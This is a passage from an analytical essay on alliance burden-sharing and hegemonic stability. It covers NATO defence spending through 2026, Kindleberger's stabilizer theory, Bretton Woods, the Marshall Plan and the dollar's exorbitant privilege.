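| All other members combined | 5.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Ratio | 1.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

By this measure, the burden was more uneven in 2014 than in 1964, even though size no longer predicted which of the other members would spend most. The gap has since narrowed quickly. Europe and Canada's share of NATO's total spending rose from 30.3 per cent in 2021 to 42.7 per cent in 2026, according to ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), an analysis from an Estonian research institute.

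The United States still accounts for a larger share of NATO's defence spending (60 per cent) than of its GDP (52 per cent), according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*. It is harder to tell whether the country pays more than its share of the benefit, because its defence budget also covers forces in the Pacific and the Middle East.

In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, NATO members promised to work towards spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence. At The Hague in June 2025, they raised the target to 5 per cent by 2035, with at least 3.5 per cent for core defence and up to 1.5 per cent for related purposes such as protecting infrastructure and networks (NATO, 2025). Members must submit annual plans, and they will review the target in 2029.

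The declaration sets no penalty for missing the 5 per cent target. Spain still opposes the target, according to ICDS, and ten members will spend only slightly more than 2 per cent this year. Revised figures reported by Reuters show that Albania, Slovenia and the Czech Republic did not reach 2 per cent in 2025, although NATO's secretary general reported in March 2026 that every ally had.

### Threat, pressure or doubt?

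The rise has three plausible explanations. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave the allies more to fear. President Donald Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, demanded that they pay more. He also gave them reason to doubt that the United States would defend them.

The timing helps separate the first explanation from the other two. These yearly changes in spending are adjusted for inflation and come from tables NATO published in June 2025. The 2025 figures are estimates.

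| Member | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | +48% | +22% |
| Estonia | +36% | +2% |
| Latvia | +34% | +13% |
| Belgium | +3% | +57% |
| Italy | −1% | +35% |
| Portugal | −2% | +29% |

Poland, Estonia and Latvia all border Russia, and they made their largest increases in the year after the invasion. Spending by Europe and Canada also rose by about 15 per cent in 2024, before Trump's return, excluding Sweden, which joined that year. This looks like a response to danger, which fits the model because a more frightened country wants more defence whatever its allies do, and in an emergency it may not cut back when they spend more. It doesn't test Olson's claim that a leader's threats lack credibility, because Poland raised its spending without the leader having to threaten it.

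Belgium, Italy and Portugal waited until 2025 to meet the target, when they all planned to spend 2.0 per cent of GDP. They were no closer to Russia than in 2023, and a government that plans to spend exactly the target amount is probably responding to a demand. Some of the increase may also come from accounting. NATO counts military pensions and some police and coastguard forces as defence spending, so a government can sometimes raise its figure by including more of what it already pays for.

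Observers at The Hague gave American pressure much of the credit. *NATO summit in The Hague* (2025), from the Polish research institute OSW, describes the new target as a response to the American president's demands and notes that the summit put less emphasis on Russia than earlier ones had. Olson and Zeckhauser had expected such appeals to fail, since small members hold back out of self-interest. From 2014 to 2021 they were nearly right, as seven years of promises and complaints raised the allies' spending only from 1.4 to 1.6 per cent of GDP. If pressure worked in 2025, it was probably because refusal now had serious consequences. If the allies feared losing trade rather than American protection, Olson's claim would still hold, since it covers only threats to withhold the collective good.

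Doubt about American protection is a more direct challenge. NATO's members promise in Article 5 of their treaty to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. On his way to The Hague, Trump said he would state his position on that promise only when he arrived, according to European Pravda's *NATO declaration on Ukraine and defence spending* (2025). The Brussels Times reports that he also hinted at leaving the alliance.

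Olson and Zeckhauser had argued that such threats should not work. Once a large country signs an alliance treaty, it gives up its best bargaining tool, the threat not to defend a member that refuses to pay. If it abandons an ally anyway, the common enemy grows stronger. Disarming to teach the others a lesson would be even worse, because the money saved would be useless if the Soviet Union then conquered the United States.

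This argument assumes that the leader itself needs a strong alliance. If an American president in 1966 believed that the Soviet Union would attack the United States after conquering Germany, he had a strong reason to defend Germany. The present administration says that Europeans should take primary responsibility for their continent's conventional defence, and in March 2026 Trump wrote that the United States "needs nothing from NATO", as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Allies who take him at his word have good reason to believe he might leave, because he thinks he would lose little by doing so. In the model's terms, Big Atlantis wants less defence than it used to, so Little Atlantis has to buy its own.

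Olson's claim therefore holds only for a leader that values the good highly. Such a leader contributes most of the resources and cannot easily frighten the others into contributing. A leader that values the good less can do so, but it is also more likely to stop contributing.

The United States has not cut its budget much, so the allies have been responding to what it might do. American spending was $824 billion in 2021 and will be about $850 billion this year, both in 2021 prices. The allies' choice of equipment may be more revealing than the amount they spend. According to ICDS, the joint purchases announced at the Ankara summit in July 2026 included tankers and surveillance aircraft. Air forces that depend on the United States for these aircraft cannot fight for long without them. Governments that only wanted to satisfy Washington could have spent the money on almost anything, though a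 larger Russian threat would also justify these purchases.

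## Why did Kindleberger think the world economy needs one stabilizer?

In *The World in Depression*, Kindleberger argued that the slump that began in 1929 became so deep and lasted so long because of "British inability and United States unwillingness to assume responsibility for stabilizing" the world economy. In his account, Britain had stabilized it until 1913 but came out of the First World War too weak to continue. The United States, which had the world's largest economy, was strong enough to take over, but its leaders put domestic interests first and did little to protect other countries from the slump. Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929–1939* (2012), draw three lessons from the book: financial markets are prone to panic, panic spreads across borders, and a dominant country has to stop it.

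### What a stabilizer does

One of the three functions Kindleberger gave the stabilizer in 1973 was to keep a relatively open market for distress goods, which producers must sell quickly at almost any price. In 1929, exporters shipped much of their coffee, copper, rubber and silk to New York unsold, and brokers there bought it with bank credit. After the stock market crashed in October, the banks were busy sorting out loans to share buyers and cut off credit to the commodity trade. Kindleberger (1988), in *The 1930s and the 1980s*, recalled that the prices of such goods fell by 10 to 25 per cent. The price of sugar from American-owned plantations, which had other sources of finance, fell much less, so the shortage of credit probably caused much of the fall in the other prices.

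Congress then made the American market harder to enter by passing the Hawley-Smoot Act, which raised tariffs in June 1930 over the protests of 1,028 economists. More than forty countries retaliated. Kindleberger rejected the theory that the tariff had caused the crash, but he thought the retaliation was disastrous when prices were already falling. When a country shuts out foreign copper, the copper goes to the remaining markets and drives the price down further there.

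The stabilizer should also provide countercyclical long-term lending, which means lending more abroad when business is bad. If the price of coffee falls, a coffee exporter can still pay for its imports and old debts as long as foreigners lend it more. American lending did not work this way. From 1928, the stock market boom raised interest rates in New York and kept American money at home, which hurt Germany, Australia, Argentina and other countries that depended on it. New foreign bond issues fell to $80 million in the third quarter of 1929. They recovered to $430 million in the second quarter of 1930, but these were largely loans that borrowers had postponed, and the revival soon faded.

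Countries that exported raw materials therefore lost sales and loans at about the same time. Most trading countries were then on the gold standard, which meant they promised to exchange their currency for gold at a fixed price. Some of the raw-material exporters gave up that promise as early as 1929. Eichengreen, who doubts much of Kindleberger's theory, agrees that the loss of lending and the new trade barriers made these countries' difficulties worse.

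The stabilizer's remaining function was to act as lender of last resort in a panic. Eichengreen (1996), in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis*, illustrates the need with a country that owes $20 billion in foreign currency and has reserves of $8 billion. It can pay interest indefinitely if its creditors are patient. If they all want their money back at once, it can repay only 40 per cent, so each creditor has reason to demand repayment before the others do. A small loss of confidence can therefore bankrupt a country that would otherwise have paid in full. A lender with enough money can stop the rush, and if creditors trust it to act, they may never start one. Kindleberger accepted the usual objection that banks lend more recklessly when they expect a rescue, but he thought panics did more harm.

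In May 1931, a large bank failed in Vienna and no lender of last resort came forward. German banks had deposits in Vienna, and London banks had lent to Germany. Investors also began to fear that banks elsewhere had similar problems, which they had no way to check. The panic spread to Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States. The Bank for International Settlements, founded in 1930 to serve central banks, tried to arrange loans for Austria but was too small and too new. The Bank of England said it was too weak to lend more to central Europe. In Kindleberger's view, France and the United States had not yet recognised their international responsibilities.

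Kindleberger expected the stabilizer to bear more than its share of the cost. A country can refuse a loan to a particular neighbour or close its market to that neighbour's goods, so loans and markets are excludable. The collective good is the stability they produce, which also benefits countries that did nothing to help.

Some of these functions cost more than others. Buying foreign copper in a slump hurts domestic mines, but lending in a panic can pay for itself. During the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve eventually offered some foreign central banks unlimited dollars at a set interest rate, with their own currencies as collateral. According to a review published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the Federal Reserve stabilized the Western financial system without subsidizing the other central banks. A dominant country may therefore be willing to lend in a panic even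 if it isn't generous.

When Kindleberger revised the book in 1986, he added two functions: policing a fairly stable system of exchange rates, and ensuring that governments coordinate their macroeconomic policies on matters such as spending and interest rates. He wanted the list to reflect experience since the early 1970s, when the major currencies began to float against one another.

But a dominant country may be bad at policing exchange rates. In a model by Eichengreen, a country that devalues takes sales from the other country, but the disruption hurts both in proportion to their size. Suppose a large country has 90 per cent of the world economy and a small one has 10 per cent. A devaluation shifts 3 units of output to the country that devalues and causes disruption that costs the two countries 10 units in total. The small country gains 3 and bears only 1 of the disruption, so it devalues.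 The large country could win back the 3 by devaluing too, but it would bear 9 of the further disruption, so it does nothing. If the two countries were equal in size, neither would devalue, because a country that did would gain 3 and lose 5.

The large country would do better to pay the small one not to devalue. If the small country devalued, it would gain a net 2 and the large country would lose 12, so any payment between those amounts would leave both better off. Like Anna with her embankment, the large country finds it easier to pay than to punish. Eichengreen acknowledged that the large country might still retaliate if it expected to deal with the same countries repeatedly and wanted a reputation for toughness.

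### Why medium-sized states wait

Kindleberger insisted that there had to be "one stabilizer" because he thought that if several countries shared these functions, each would leave the work to the others. His main example was France, which Kirkus Reviews quoted him in 1973 as describing as "not quite big enough to have responsibility forced on it", though it was also too big to be excused. A very small country cannot save the system, and a dominant one knows that nobody else will. A medium-sized country can do real damage by looking after itself, but can still hope that another country will step in.

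A simple example shows how this hope can be dangerous. Suppose each of three equal countries will lose 100 in a panic, and any of them could stop it with a loan that costs the lender 60. Each would rather lend than suffer the panic, but would prefer that another country lend. If they have to decide at the same moment and cannot agree on which of them should lend, each has to guess what the others will do.

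Each of the three countries waits with probability p. A country that lends is 40 better off than it would be in the panic. A country that waits avoids the loss of 100 unless both of the others wait too, so its expected gain is 100 × (1 − p²). The two choices are equally good when p² = 0.6, or p is about 0.77. The probability that all three wait is then p³, or about 46 per cent. A single country with the same stake would always lend.

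Real governments can talk to one another, and after 1961 the main central banks had a standing arrangement, the swap network, to lend each other their currencies. Kindleberger thought the network was ideal for an emergency in which a lender may have to act within hours. But the central banks with strong currencies had to lead it, and he had seen it falter when one of them appeared to be holding back. In *The World in Depression, a Money View*, Mehrling (2015) finds another reason in Kindleberger's belief that a system with several leading currencies is unstable in itself, so cooperation between their governments would not be enough.

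The World Economic Conference of 1933 seemed to Kindleberger to confirm the need for a leader. The nationalists among President Franklin Roosevelt's advisers won out over the internationalists, and Roosevelt declined to lead the conference. Kindleberger thought this guaranteed that the depression would continue. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France made a modest agreement on exchange rates, but it came too late to do much good.

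But Roosevelt's refusal is poor evidence that medium-sized states wait for one another, because the United States was the one country that could have led. Olson's condition helps explain why it did not, since even the largest member may have too little at stake to supply a collective good alone. Eichengreen notes that in the 1920s American prosperity depended less on rapid growth in trade than Britain's did.

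At the end of the 1973 book, Kindleberger listed three good outcomes: renewed American leadership, European leadership, or international institutions to which states had given up some sovereignty. He found the last more attractive than having a single leader, but perhaps the least likely of the three. The bad outcomes were that the United States and Europe would compete for leadership, that one would be unable to lead and the other unwilling, or that each would block the other's plans without offering any of its own.

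### How an account of one depression became a theory

Kindleberger set out to explain the 1930s, but political scientists soon turned his explanation into a general theory. They had a practical reason to be interested, because the United States seemed to be losing the dominance on which, in his account, stability depended. In 1944, the wartime allies had agreed at Bretton Woods on a system of fixed exchange rates centred on the dollar, which the United States promised to exchange for gold. It ended that promise in 1971. Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, adds that the American share of world output fell from a third in 1950 to less than a quarter 25 years later.

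Robert Gilpin wrote in 1975 that a liberal world economy "requires a power to manage and stabilize the system", and acknowledged his debt to Kindleberger. But Gilpin thought powerful states build such an economy because it serves their own interests. By 1981 he had developed this into a theory of how international orders rise and fall. The strongest states set the rules, and rising states try to change them as long as they expect to gain more than they lose by trying.

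In a narrower version of the theory, published in 1976, Stephen Krasner argued that world trade is most likely to be open while a hegemon is growing stronger, but his historical evidence only partly supported this. Robert Keohane named the theory "hegemonic stability" in a 1980 paper, though he did not accept it. Kindleberger had written of leadership, and his admirers still object to the word "hegemony".

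The disagreement about motives leads to different predictions. Kindleberger's stabilizer keeps its market open in a slump because the whole system needs it to. In what Webb and Krasner call the security version of the theory, a powerful state may restrict trade, even trade that would make every country richer, if a rival would gain more from it and become a threat. Gilpin had pointed out that Britain at its height had no rival comparable to the Soviet Union. The United States could therefore have reasons to help its allies that Britain had lacked, and reasons to exclude its enemies.

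Kindleberger's confidence in leadership came partly from his own career. For two years after the Second World War he ran economic policy towards Germany and Austria at the State Department, then advised on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe. Meardon (2014), in *On Kindleberger and Hegemony*, traces his attachment to the idea of a single stabilizer to those years, when he also took some part in the West German currency reform of 1948. In the 1990s, Kindleberger and an old colleague, Taylor Ostrander, wrote an essay on that reform. Meardon sees the essay as an attempt to reclaim the theory from the scholars who had developed it.

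Kindleberger's experience in occupied Germany may have strengthened a belief he already held. In a 1941 essay quoted in INET's review, he wrote that the United States was "compelled to assume world responsibilities" because it could not escape the effects of events abroad. Occupied Germany was also an unusual place to learn about leadership, because the Allied authorities could impose a new currency there, while no government could have imposed a monetary policy on France in 1931.

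Kindleberger's critics also drew on experience. Tooze, in *How to Mishandle a Crisis*, suggests that the collapse of Bretton Woods led Eichengreen and his generation to believe that the world economy did not need American hegemony. The record of the 1930s is a better guide to who was right than either side's personal experience.

### Would a larger loan have stopped the crisis of 1931?

When the panic reached London, Britain quickly raised about $650 million in New York and Paris, according to Eichengreen, and emergency lending to all the countries in trouble came to about $1 billion, roughly a tenth of all international short-term debt and 5 per cent of world imports. In the mid-1970s, the quotas that members pay in to finance the International Monetary Fund's loans were a smaller share of world imports. The money came from a coalition of creditor countries, so the medium-sized states did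 not all wait for one another. Britain still left the gold standard in September 1931, and some two dozen countries devalued soon afterwards.

Whether more money would have saved the pound depends on why investors were selling it. If they had panicked, like the creditors of the country that owed $20 billion, a large enough loan might have reassured them. If Britain could no longer maintain the pound's fixed price in gold, a loan would only have postponed the devaluation. People who hold the second view usually cite the government's budget deficit and the collapse of foreign demand for British exports.

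Historians still disagree about how much the deficit mattered, although the Labour government fell in August 1931 because its members could not agree how to reduce it. The loss of trade seems to have been small compared with the short-term money the Bank of England could attract. This is some evidence for the first view. If that view is right, a bigger lender might have got Britain through the crisis, but the loans would have had to be extremely large, even by the standards of British lending before 1914 or American lending after 1944.

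A successful rescue loan might also have prolonged the slump by keeping Britain on gold. Eichengreen argued in his later work that the gold standard itself spread falling prices from one country to another.

The distribution of gold was a deeper problem than the size of the loans. When gold flowed into a country, its central bank was supposed to let the money supply grow to offset the contraction in the countries that had lost the gold. The United States and France took in gold but largely kept it from increasing their money supplies, a practice called sterilization. As History News Network explains, other countries had to tighten credit without the benefit of an expansion in the United States.

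France's share of the world's gold reserves rose from 7 per cent in 1927 to 27 per cent in 1932, according to *Did France Cause the Great Depression?*, a paper by the economist Douglas Irwin. By the end of 1932, France and the United States together had nearly 63 per cent of the world's central monetary gold. Irwin's simulations suggest that world prices, which collapsed between 1929 and 1933, would have risen slightly if they had kept their historical relationship to gold reserves. The simulations cannot prove that this relationship would have held in such unusual years, but the gap between simulated and actual prices is large enough to make gold hoarding a serious explanation for the collapse.

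Kindleberger's theory can account for some of this. Central banks raised interest rates to attract gold from one another, and because they all did it, the main effect was to make credit expensive everywhere. Before 1914, the Bank of England had been strong enough to take the others' reactions into account when it set its own rate. Eichengreen considers this contrast the strongest evidence that a hegemon matters. But by the 1920s central banks were also under pressure to protect jobs at home, so even a powerful leader would have had more trouble getting them to follow.

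France and the United States could have remedied the hoarding by letting their gold inflows expand credit at home. This would have helped their own economies as well as everyone else's, and it did not require a rescuer with unlimited funds. Kindleberger was right that no government looked after the system as a whole. His case is strongest for 1928–30, when American lending dried up and tariffs rose, because the United States could have done most to prevent both. By the summer of 1931, it is much less clear that any one lender could have stopped the crisis.

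### Britain as a borrower

When Kindleberger contrasted the 1930s with the years before 1914, he assumed that Britain had stabilized the earlier system. London was certainly its centre. By one estimate, traders settled 60 per cent of world trade in sterling bills, which were short-term promises to pay in pounds. When the Bank of England raised its interest rate, money flowed to London even if other central banks raised theirs too. John Maynard Keynes wrote that the Bank could almost have claimed to conduct the international orchestra.

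In a crisis, however, the Bank of England could need help itself. Eichengreen notes that in 1873, 1890 and 1907 it was a "borrower of last resort", with Paris as the lender. Kindleberger's own research on financial crises pointed to the same facts. One could defend the theory by calling Paris a hegemon as well, but that would mean no single country was managing the system.

Eichengreen's later book, *Golden Fetters* (1992), attributes the stability of the old gold standard to cooperation and to credibility, the public's confidence that governments would keep their commitments. Governments then faced little pressure to put jobs ahead of the value of the currency, so investors could expect a central bank to defend its gold reserves. Central banks also helped one another when those reserves ran low.

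Much of the world did not share in this stability. When London raised its interest rate, the central banks of continental Europe protected themselves by raising theirs, which drew money out of poorer countries overseas. Many of those countries lacked the financial markets or central banks to resist, and they were the main ones that had trouble keeping their currencies convertible into gold. Eichengreen therefore describes the European powers as a collective hegemon that kept most of the benefit for itself.

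Kindleberger (1990), in *Historical Economics*, still maintained that the world had generally had one dominant financial centre at a time since the Renaissance, from Florence and Venice to London and New York, though its dominance was never complete. London's position gave Britain great influence, but London sometimes needed rescuing itself, so other centres could not rely on it to rescue them. Eichengreen concluded that a lone lender of last resort must be far stronger than all its rivals, which Britain was not in the 1870s and the United States no longer was in the 1960s. The clearest example he found was the United States just after the Second World War.

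## What did the United States supply after 1945, and who paid?

When the Second World War ended, American factories made most of the machinery that other countries needed to rebuild, and the United States soon held 60 per cent of the world's monetary gold. Keohane, cited by Eichengreen, called this predominance unprecedented, greater even than Britain's before 1914. If a dominant country ever paid for collective goods that others enjoyed free, we would expect it to have done so in these years. Over the next 25 years, the United States supplied emergency loans, grants, access to its market and a currency in which other governments could keep their reserves. Some of these cost it a good deal, but it probably made money by supplying the currency.

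### A smaller fund than Keynes wanted

The negotiations that ended at Bretton Woods in 1944 began with two plans, one by Keynes for Britain and the other by Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury. Both provided loans for countries that ran short of foreign currency, but they differed in how much the main lender would have to risk.

Keynes wanted a bank for central banks that would create its own currency, called bancor. A country that imported more than it exported could overdraw its account up to a set limit without asking permission, and the country that sold it the goods would receive bancor. Everyone expected the United States to be the main seller after the war. The overdraft limits totaled $26 billion, of which $23 billion belonged to countries other than the United States, so Americans might have had to ship $23 billion of goods in return for bancor they had no immediate use for.

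White proposed a fund into which each member would pay a fixed sum. The United States would put in $2 billion of the $5 billion total and could not be asked for more. The fund would also decide who could borrow, as an American bank does.

| | Keynes's plan | White's plan | Agreement of 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total resources | $26 billion | $5 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Most the United States might have to provide | $23 billion | $2 billion | $2.75 billion |

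The Americans got almost everything they wanted on monetary issues. Their maximum contribution to the new International Monetary Fund was about an eighth of what Keynes had proposed.

The Americans gave more ground on the rules. White had first wanted the Fund to have a veto over any change in a member's exchange rate, and the Americans later proposed that 80 per cent of the members should have to approve one. Under the final agreement, the Fund could not object to a devaluation that was needed to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term that nobody defined. The Fund later treated only one exchange-rate change as unauthorised. Britain's unemployment rate had rarely fallen below 10 per cent between 1920 and 1938, so its officials wanted to be able to devalue instead of forcing down wages and prices at home.

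Britain also won the right to keep some exchange controls, which are limits on buying foreign currency. It had paid for many wartime imports in pounds that the sellers left on deposit in London, and it could not have paid them if they had all asked for gold or dollars. The Americans had wanted members to abolish all controls within months. The compromise let members restrict movements of capital but generally not payments for trade. Britain could therefore stop a run on the wartime deposits, and the United States had some assurance that Britain would not use controls to steer depositors into buying from British firms.

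Britain failed to get any real obligation imposed on countries with a trade surplus. A country in deficit eventually runs out of reserves and has to cut its spending, but a country in surplus can accumulate gold indefinitely, as France and the United States had done around 1930. Keynes wanted to charge surplus countries for their balances to encourage them to buy more or raise the value of their currencies. The agreement only let members ration their purchases from a country whose currency the Fund had run short of, and they never used this power.

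According to Eichengreen, the United States compromised because it needed an agreement as much as Britain did. It wanted to settle the terms while the war kept enemy countries out of the talks and limited the role of occupied allies. That timing left it few countries to play off against one another. Britain still had the world's second-largest economy and in practice spoke for many other countries. The concessions were also cheap, since letting Britain devalue cost the US Treasury nothing.

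The Fund's loans were excludable. Under its founding articles, a member was "entitled" to buy the currency it needed, but in 1948 the Fund's directors asserted a right to limit access and attach conditions, which became stricter the more a country borrowed. Countries were harder to exclude from the benefits of stable exchange rates. The Soviet Union never joined the Fund, but it could still trade with countries whose currencies held steady.

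### The Marshall Plan: generosity or leverage?

The Fund was far too small to meet the postwar demand for dollars. Europe needed American machinery, food and fuel but had little to sell in return. In 1947, the American trade surplus reached $10.1 billion, more than three times the country's entire commitment to the Fund. Other governments were happy to hold dollars but could not earn enough of them, a problem known at the time as the dollar shortage.

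The Marshall Plan supplied the missing dollars, mostly as gifts. Eichengreen puts the grants at $11.6 billion between mid-1948 and mid-1952, roughly 1 per cent of American output in those years. The economic historian Albrecht Ritschl gives a total of $13 billion for 1948–51, including some loans, or about $100 billion at 2003 prices. Ritschl explains that the planners deliberately kept the loans small. European countries could have repaid them only by earning dollars, and they needed help because they could not do that.

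A shipment of American wheat to France fed only the French, so the aid was excludable. The collective good was a Western Europe that could trade, support itself and resist Soviet pressure, which benefited every country in the region and the United States too. Eastern European countries got neither the aid nor much of the recovery, because the Soviet government refused to take part and made them refuse too.

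A government that received an aid grant had to set aside an equal amount of its own currency and get American approval before spending it. Congress voted the aid one year at a time, so each recipient had to think about the next instalment. The United States could stop paying one uncooperative government and still help the rest, so Olson's doubts about a large member's threats do not apply here. It could not have done this with a shared good such as deterrence.

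In the traditional account, the United States funded Europe's recovery mainly because it wanted Europe to prosper, and it gained only because prosperity made the continent more stable. Revisionist historians argue that it used the money to extract concessions. Eichengreen lists three: European countries had to give West German exports the same tariff treatment as other countries' goods, let the International Monetary Fund oversee their exchange rates, and agree to links between Switzerland and the organisation that coordinated the recovery programme.

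These examples are evidence of American leverage, but of an unusual kind, because none of the three concessions gave American exporters an advantage over anyone else. A revived German economy would buy from its neighbours as well as compete with them. The United States had its own reasons to want German recovery, since it was paying to feed its zone of occupied Germany. On this evidence, the Marshall Plan pushed other governments into arrangements that served American interests and left those governments better off too.

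The aid's contribution to Europe's recovery is less certain. It averaged about 2.5 per cent of the recipients' combined national income and, even at its height, could have financed at most a fifth of their investment. If the recipients had put every dollar into new machines and buildings, and each dollar had raised annual output by 30 cents, four years of aid would have made their output about 3 per cent higher. That is a useful gain, but it would explain little of a boom that lasted two decades.

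The countries that received the most Marshall Plan aid did not grow the fastest. West Germany grew fastest during the Plan years, although its share of the aid was not large. But it also had the most to recover, because industrial production in the three western occupation zones in 1947 was only 34 per cent of the 1938 level. Aid also tended to go to the countries with the worst dollar shortages. If it helped them keep pace with the others, a comparison of aid and growth would show no effect.

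In 1984, the historian Alan Milward argued that Marshall Plan aid was too small to do much directly for growth, and that the United States could not remake Europe to its own design. Eichengreen and DeLong replied in the 1990s that the plan mainly affected policy. The dollars let governments stabilize their currencies and lift controls sooner, without first making voters accept deep cuts in consumption. Eichengreen had already written that European countries certainly could not have relaxed their controls so quickly without American help. This is the more convincing explanation of how a small sum could have had a large effect, but it is harder to test because nobody knows what those governments would have done without the money.

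### Why America put up with barriers to its own exports

Twenty-three countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in October 1947. Under its central rule, a tariff cut offered to one member applied to all. If the United States lowered its duty on Belgian glass, French glass also came in at the lower rate, even if France had offered nothing in return. The rule made each cut a collective good among the members and gave them some reason to free ride. Negotiators limited free riding by bargaining over each product with the country that sold the most of it. Countries outside the agreement had no right to the lower rates.

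By the usual estimate, the United States cut its tariffs by an average of about a fifth in this first round. Inflation lowered them further, because Congress had set many duties as a fixed number of cents per pound or yard, which became a smaller share of the price as prices rose. American consumers benefited from both changes, while American firms that competed with the imports bore the cost.

The United States also tolerated trade practices that the GATT was supposed to end. European governments discriminated against goods from the dollar area, and both they and Japan gave their firms special incentives to export to America. The United States kept its market open to their exports. Eichengreen counts this as an example of the open market for distress goods on Kindleberger's list.

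This tolerance had a limited cost at first, because Europe was spending nearly every dollar it could get. Its controls mostly determined which American firms made the sales, and had less effect on how much America sold in total. If a government stopped its citizens from buying American tobacco, it could spend the dollars it saved on American machine tools, so toolmakers gained sales that tobacco growers lost. Once Europe recovered and began to accumulate dollars, a barrier to American goods could reduce total sales.

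The discrimination continued in various forms, and security is one explanation. An essay in The American Prospect (1990) argued that the United States often had to accept one-sided free trade to avoid offending its allies. The essay called for a tougher trade policy, so it was likely to stress American sacrifice, but it also listed American departures from free trade: farm price supports, textile quotas, preferences in buying weapons, and "voluntary" limits that the United States pressed other countries to place on their exports. The United States kept its market more open than it had been in 1930, though it protected some of the industries in which poorer countries could compete best.

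### How the dollar system undermined itself

Governments that fix their exchange rates need reserves, which they can sell to support their currencies when imports rise or nervous investors sell them. As trade grew after the war, governments wanted more reserves than gold mining could supply. The dollar filled much of the gap because governments could exchange it for gold at $35 an ounce. World reserves rose by 29 per cent between 1949 and 1958. According to Eichengreen, dollars accounted for about half of the increase, gold for less than a third, and the International Monetary Fund for a fifteenth.

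The rest of the world could build up dollars only by receiving more of them from the United States than it paid back. The Marshall Plan and American spending on the Korean War made this possible. By 1950, more dollars were leaving the United States in grants, loans and investments than its trade surplus brought in. Each government's dollars belonged to it alone, but all governments benefited from the stable exchange rates that those dollars helped to maintain.

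As early as 1947, the Belgian-born economist Robert Triffin saw a flaw in this arrangement: foreign governments' dollar reserves could outgrow the American gold backing them. In 1958, for every $25 of dollar reserves, the world held $100 of gold reserves, half of it in the United States. If governments wanted their total reserves to grow by 4 per cent a year, while the gold stock grew by only 1 per cent and all the new gold went to other countries, dollars would have to make up the difference. After six years, the $25 of dollar reserves would have grown to $52, while the United States would still have only $50 of gold to honour its promise.

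In 1949, American gold was worth six times the dollar claims of foreign governments, but from 1965 the claims exceeded the gold. If the United States had stopped sending dollars abroad, the world would have run short of reserves. Continuing to send them gradually destroyed the confidence in the dollar that the system relied on, because governments had more and more reason to doubt that they could exchange their dollars for gold.

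The United States could have raised the official price of gold, as some economists recommended. At $70 an ounce, the same gold would have covered twice as many dollars. But Eichengreen points out that the shortage would eventually have returned, and that governments would have expected another increase and asked for gold sooner.

Many governments already had a good reason to ask for gold. If the price stayed at $35 an ounce, they would lose only the interest on their dollars, and if it rose, they would make a large profit. In 1965 France decided to convert about $300 million into gold, and it then increased its monthly purchases. French officials complained that other countries' willingness to hold dollars let Americans buy foreign companies and fight in Vietnam on credit. The French economist Jacques Rueff compared the system to a children's game in which "the winners return their marbles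 to the losers".

Most other governments held on to their dollars. After Britain devalued the pound in November 1967, investors rushed to buy gold, believing the dollar would be next. The United States and several European countries sold gold through the gold pool, a joint arrangement to keep the price at $35 an ounce. By the time the London gold market closed in March 1968, the pool had sold $3 billion of gold, of which $2.2 billion was American.

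The United States bore nearly three-quarters of the cost of the defence, and its partners paid the rest. Their share was larger than Olson's model would predict for small members of a privileged group. They may have valued fixed exchange rates enough to contribute, or been afraid to refuse. Eichengreen thinks American economic, military and diplomatic influence encouraged governments to keep their dollars, and perhaps compelled some of them, but that they also saw the system as a collective good worth defending. When currencies came under pressure in the 1960s, a group of ten rich countries organised the rescues together.

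The arrangement also put American industry at a disadvantage. Other countries could devalue against the dollar, and many did, starting with a round of European devaluations in 1949. The United States had no simple way to respond, because the other currencies were pegged to the dollar. If the dollar was too expensive for much of this period, American exporters lost sales. They may also have missed experience that would have made them more efficient, and so fallen further behind. Eichengreen considers this last effect plausible but unproven. If it occurred, acting as stabilizer gradually weakened the United States.

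President Richard Nixon ended the exchange of dollars for gold in August 1971. Governments that had kept their dollars out of loyalty or caution could no longer get gold for them at $35 an ounce, and the price soon rose far above that. France did better by exchanging its dollars early, and the governments that had done most to support the system bore part of the cost when it ended.

### What the United States earns from the dollar, and what it loses in crises

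In 1965, the French finance minister, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, called the dollar's position an "exorbitant privilege". Gourinchas and Rey (2022), in *Exorbitant Privilege and Exorbitant Duty*, tried to measure it by comparing the annual return Americans earn on all their assets abroad with the return foreigners earn on all theirs in the United States. From 1952 to 2015, Americans earned between 2 and 3 percentage points more a year.

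The gap arises largely because foreigners hold a great deal of American government debt and other safe assets that are easy to sell, while Americans hold more foreign shares and businesses. The United States is therefore like a bank that borrows from its depositors at low interest rates and invests their money in riskier ventures.

Suppose a country owns $100 billion of foreign shares and owes foreigners $100 billion in bonds. In an ordinary year, the shares return $6 billion and the bonds cost $3 billion, so the country gains $3 billion even though it owes as much as it owns. In a crisis, the shares fall by $20 billion and nervous investors bid up the bonds by $4 billion. The country loses $24 billion, as much as it gains in eight ordinary years.

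During the financial crisis, between the end of 2007 and early 2009, what Americans owned abroad, minus what they owed foreigners, fell by 20 per cent of American GDP. Changes in the value of existing holdings accounted for about 14 percentage points of this. The euro crisis caused a similar valuation loss, of about 16 per cent of GDP, between 2010 and 2012. Gourinchas and Rey call these losses an "exorbitant duty". They argue that the United States in effect sells the world insurance, collecting a premium in normal years and paying out in bad ones.

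The insurance has been profitable so far. The average gain of 2 to 3 points covers the whole period, including both crises, so it is already net of the payouts. An insurer would expect some profit for taking on risk, but this profit may be larger than the risk alone would justify. *Exorbitant Privilège and Exorbitant Duty*, a 2025 update by Gourinchas, Rey and Andreolli, fits a model of the insurance arrangement to the data. The model reproduces the crisis loss of 14 per cent of GDP almost exactly, but it gives an ordinary gain of only 1.4 per cent a year, about half of the 2.7 per cent it was meant to match. The estimate is imprecise. If it is roughly right, some of the gain may be what other economists have called a monopoly rent, the extra profit a seller makes because buyers have no good alternative.

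The update also changed the history of the privilege.

| American excess return (percentage points a year) | 2022 paper | 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–72 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 1973–2015 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Whole period | 2.5 | 2.4 |

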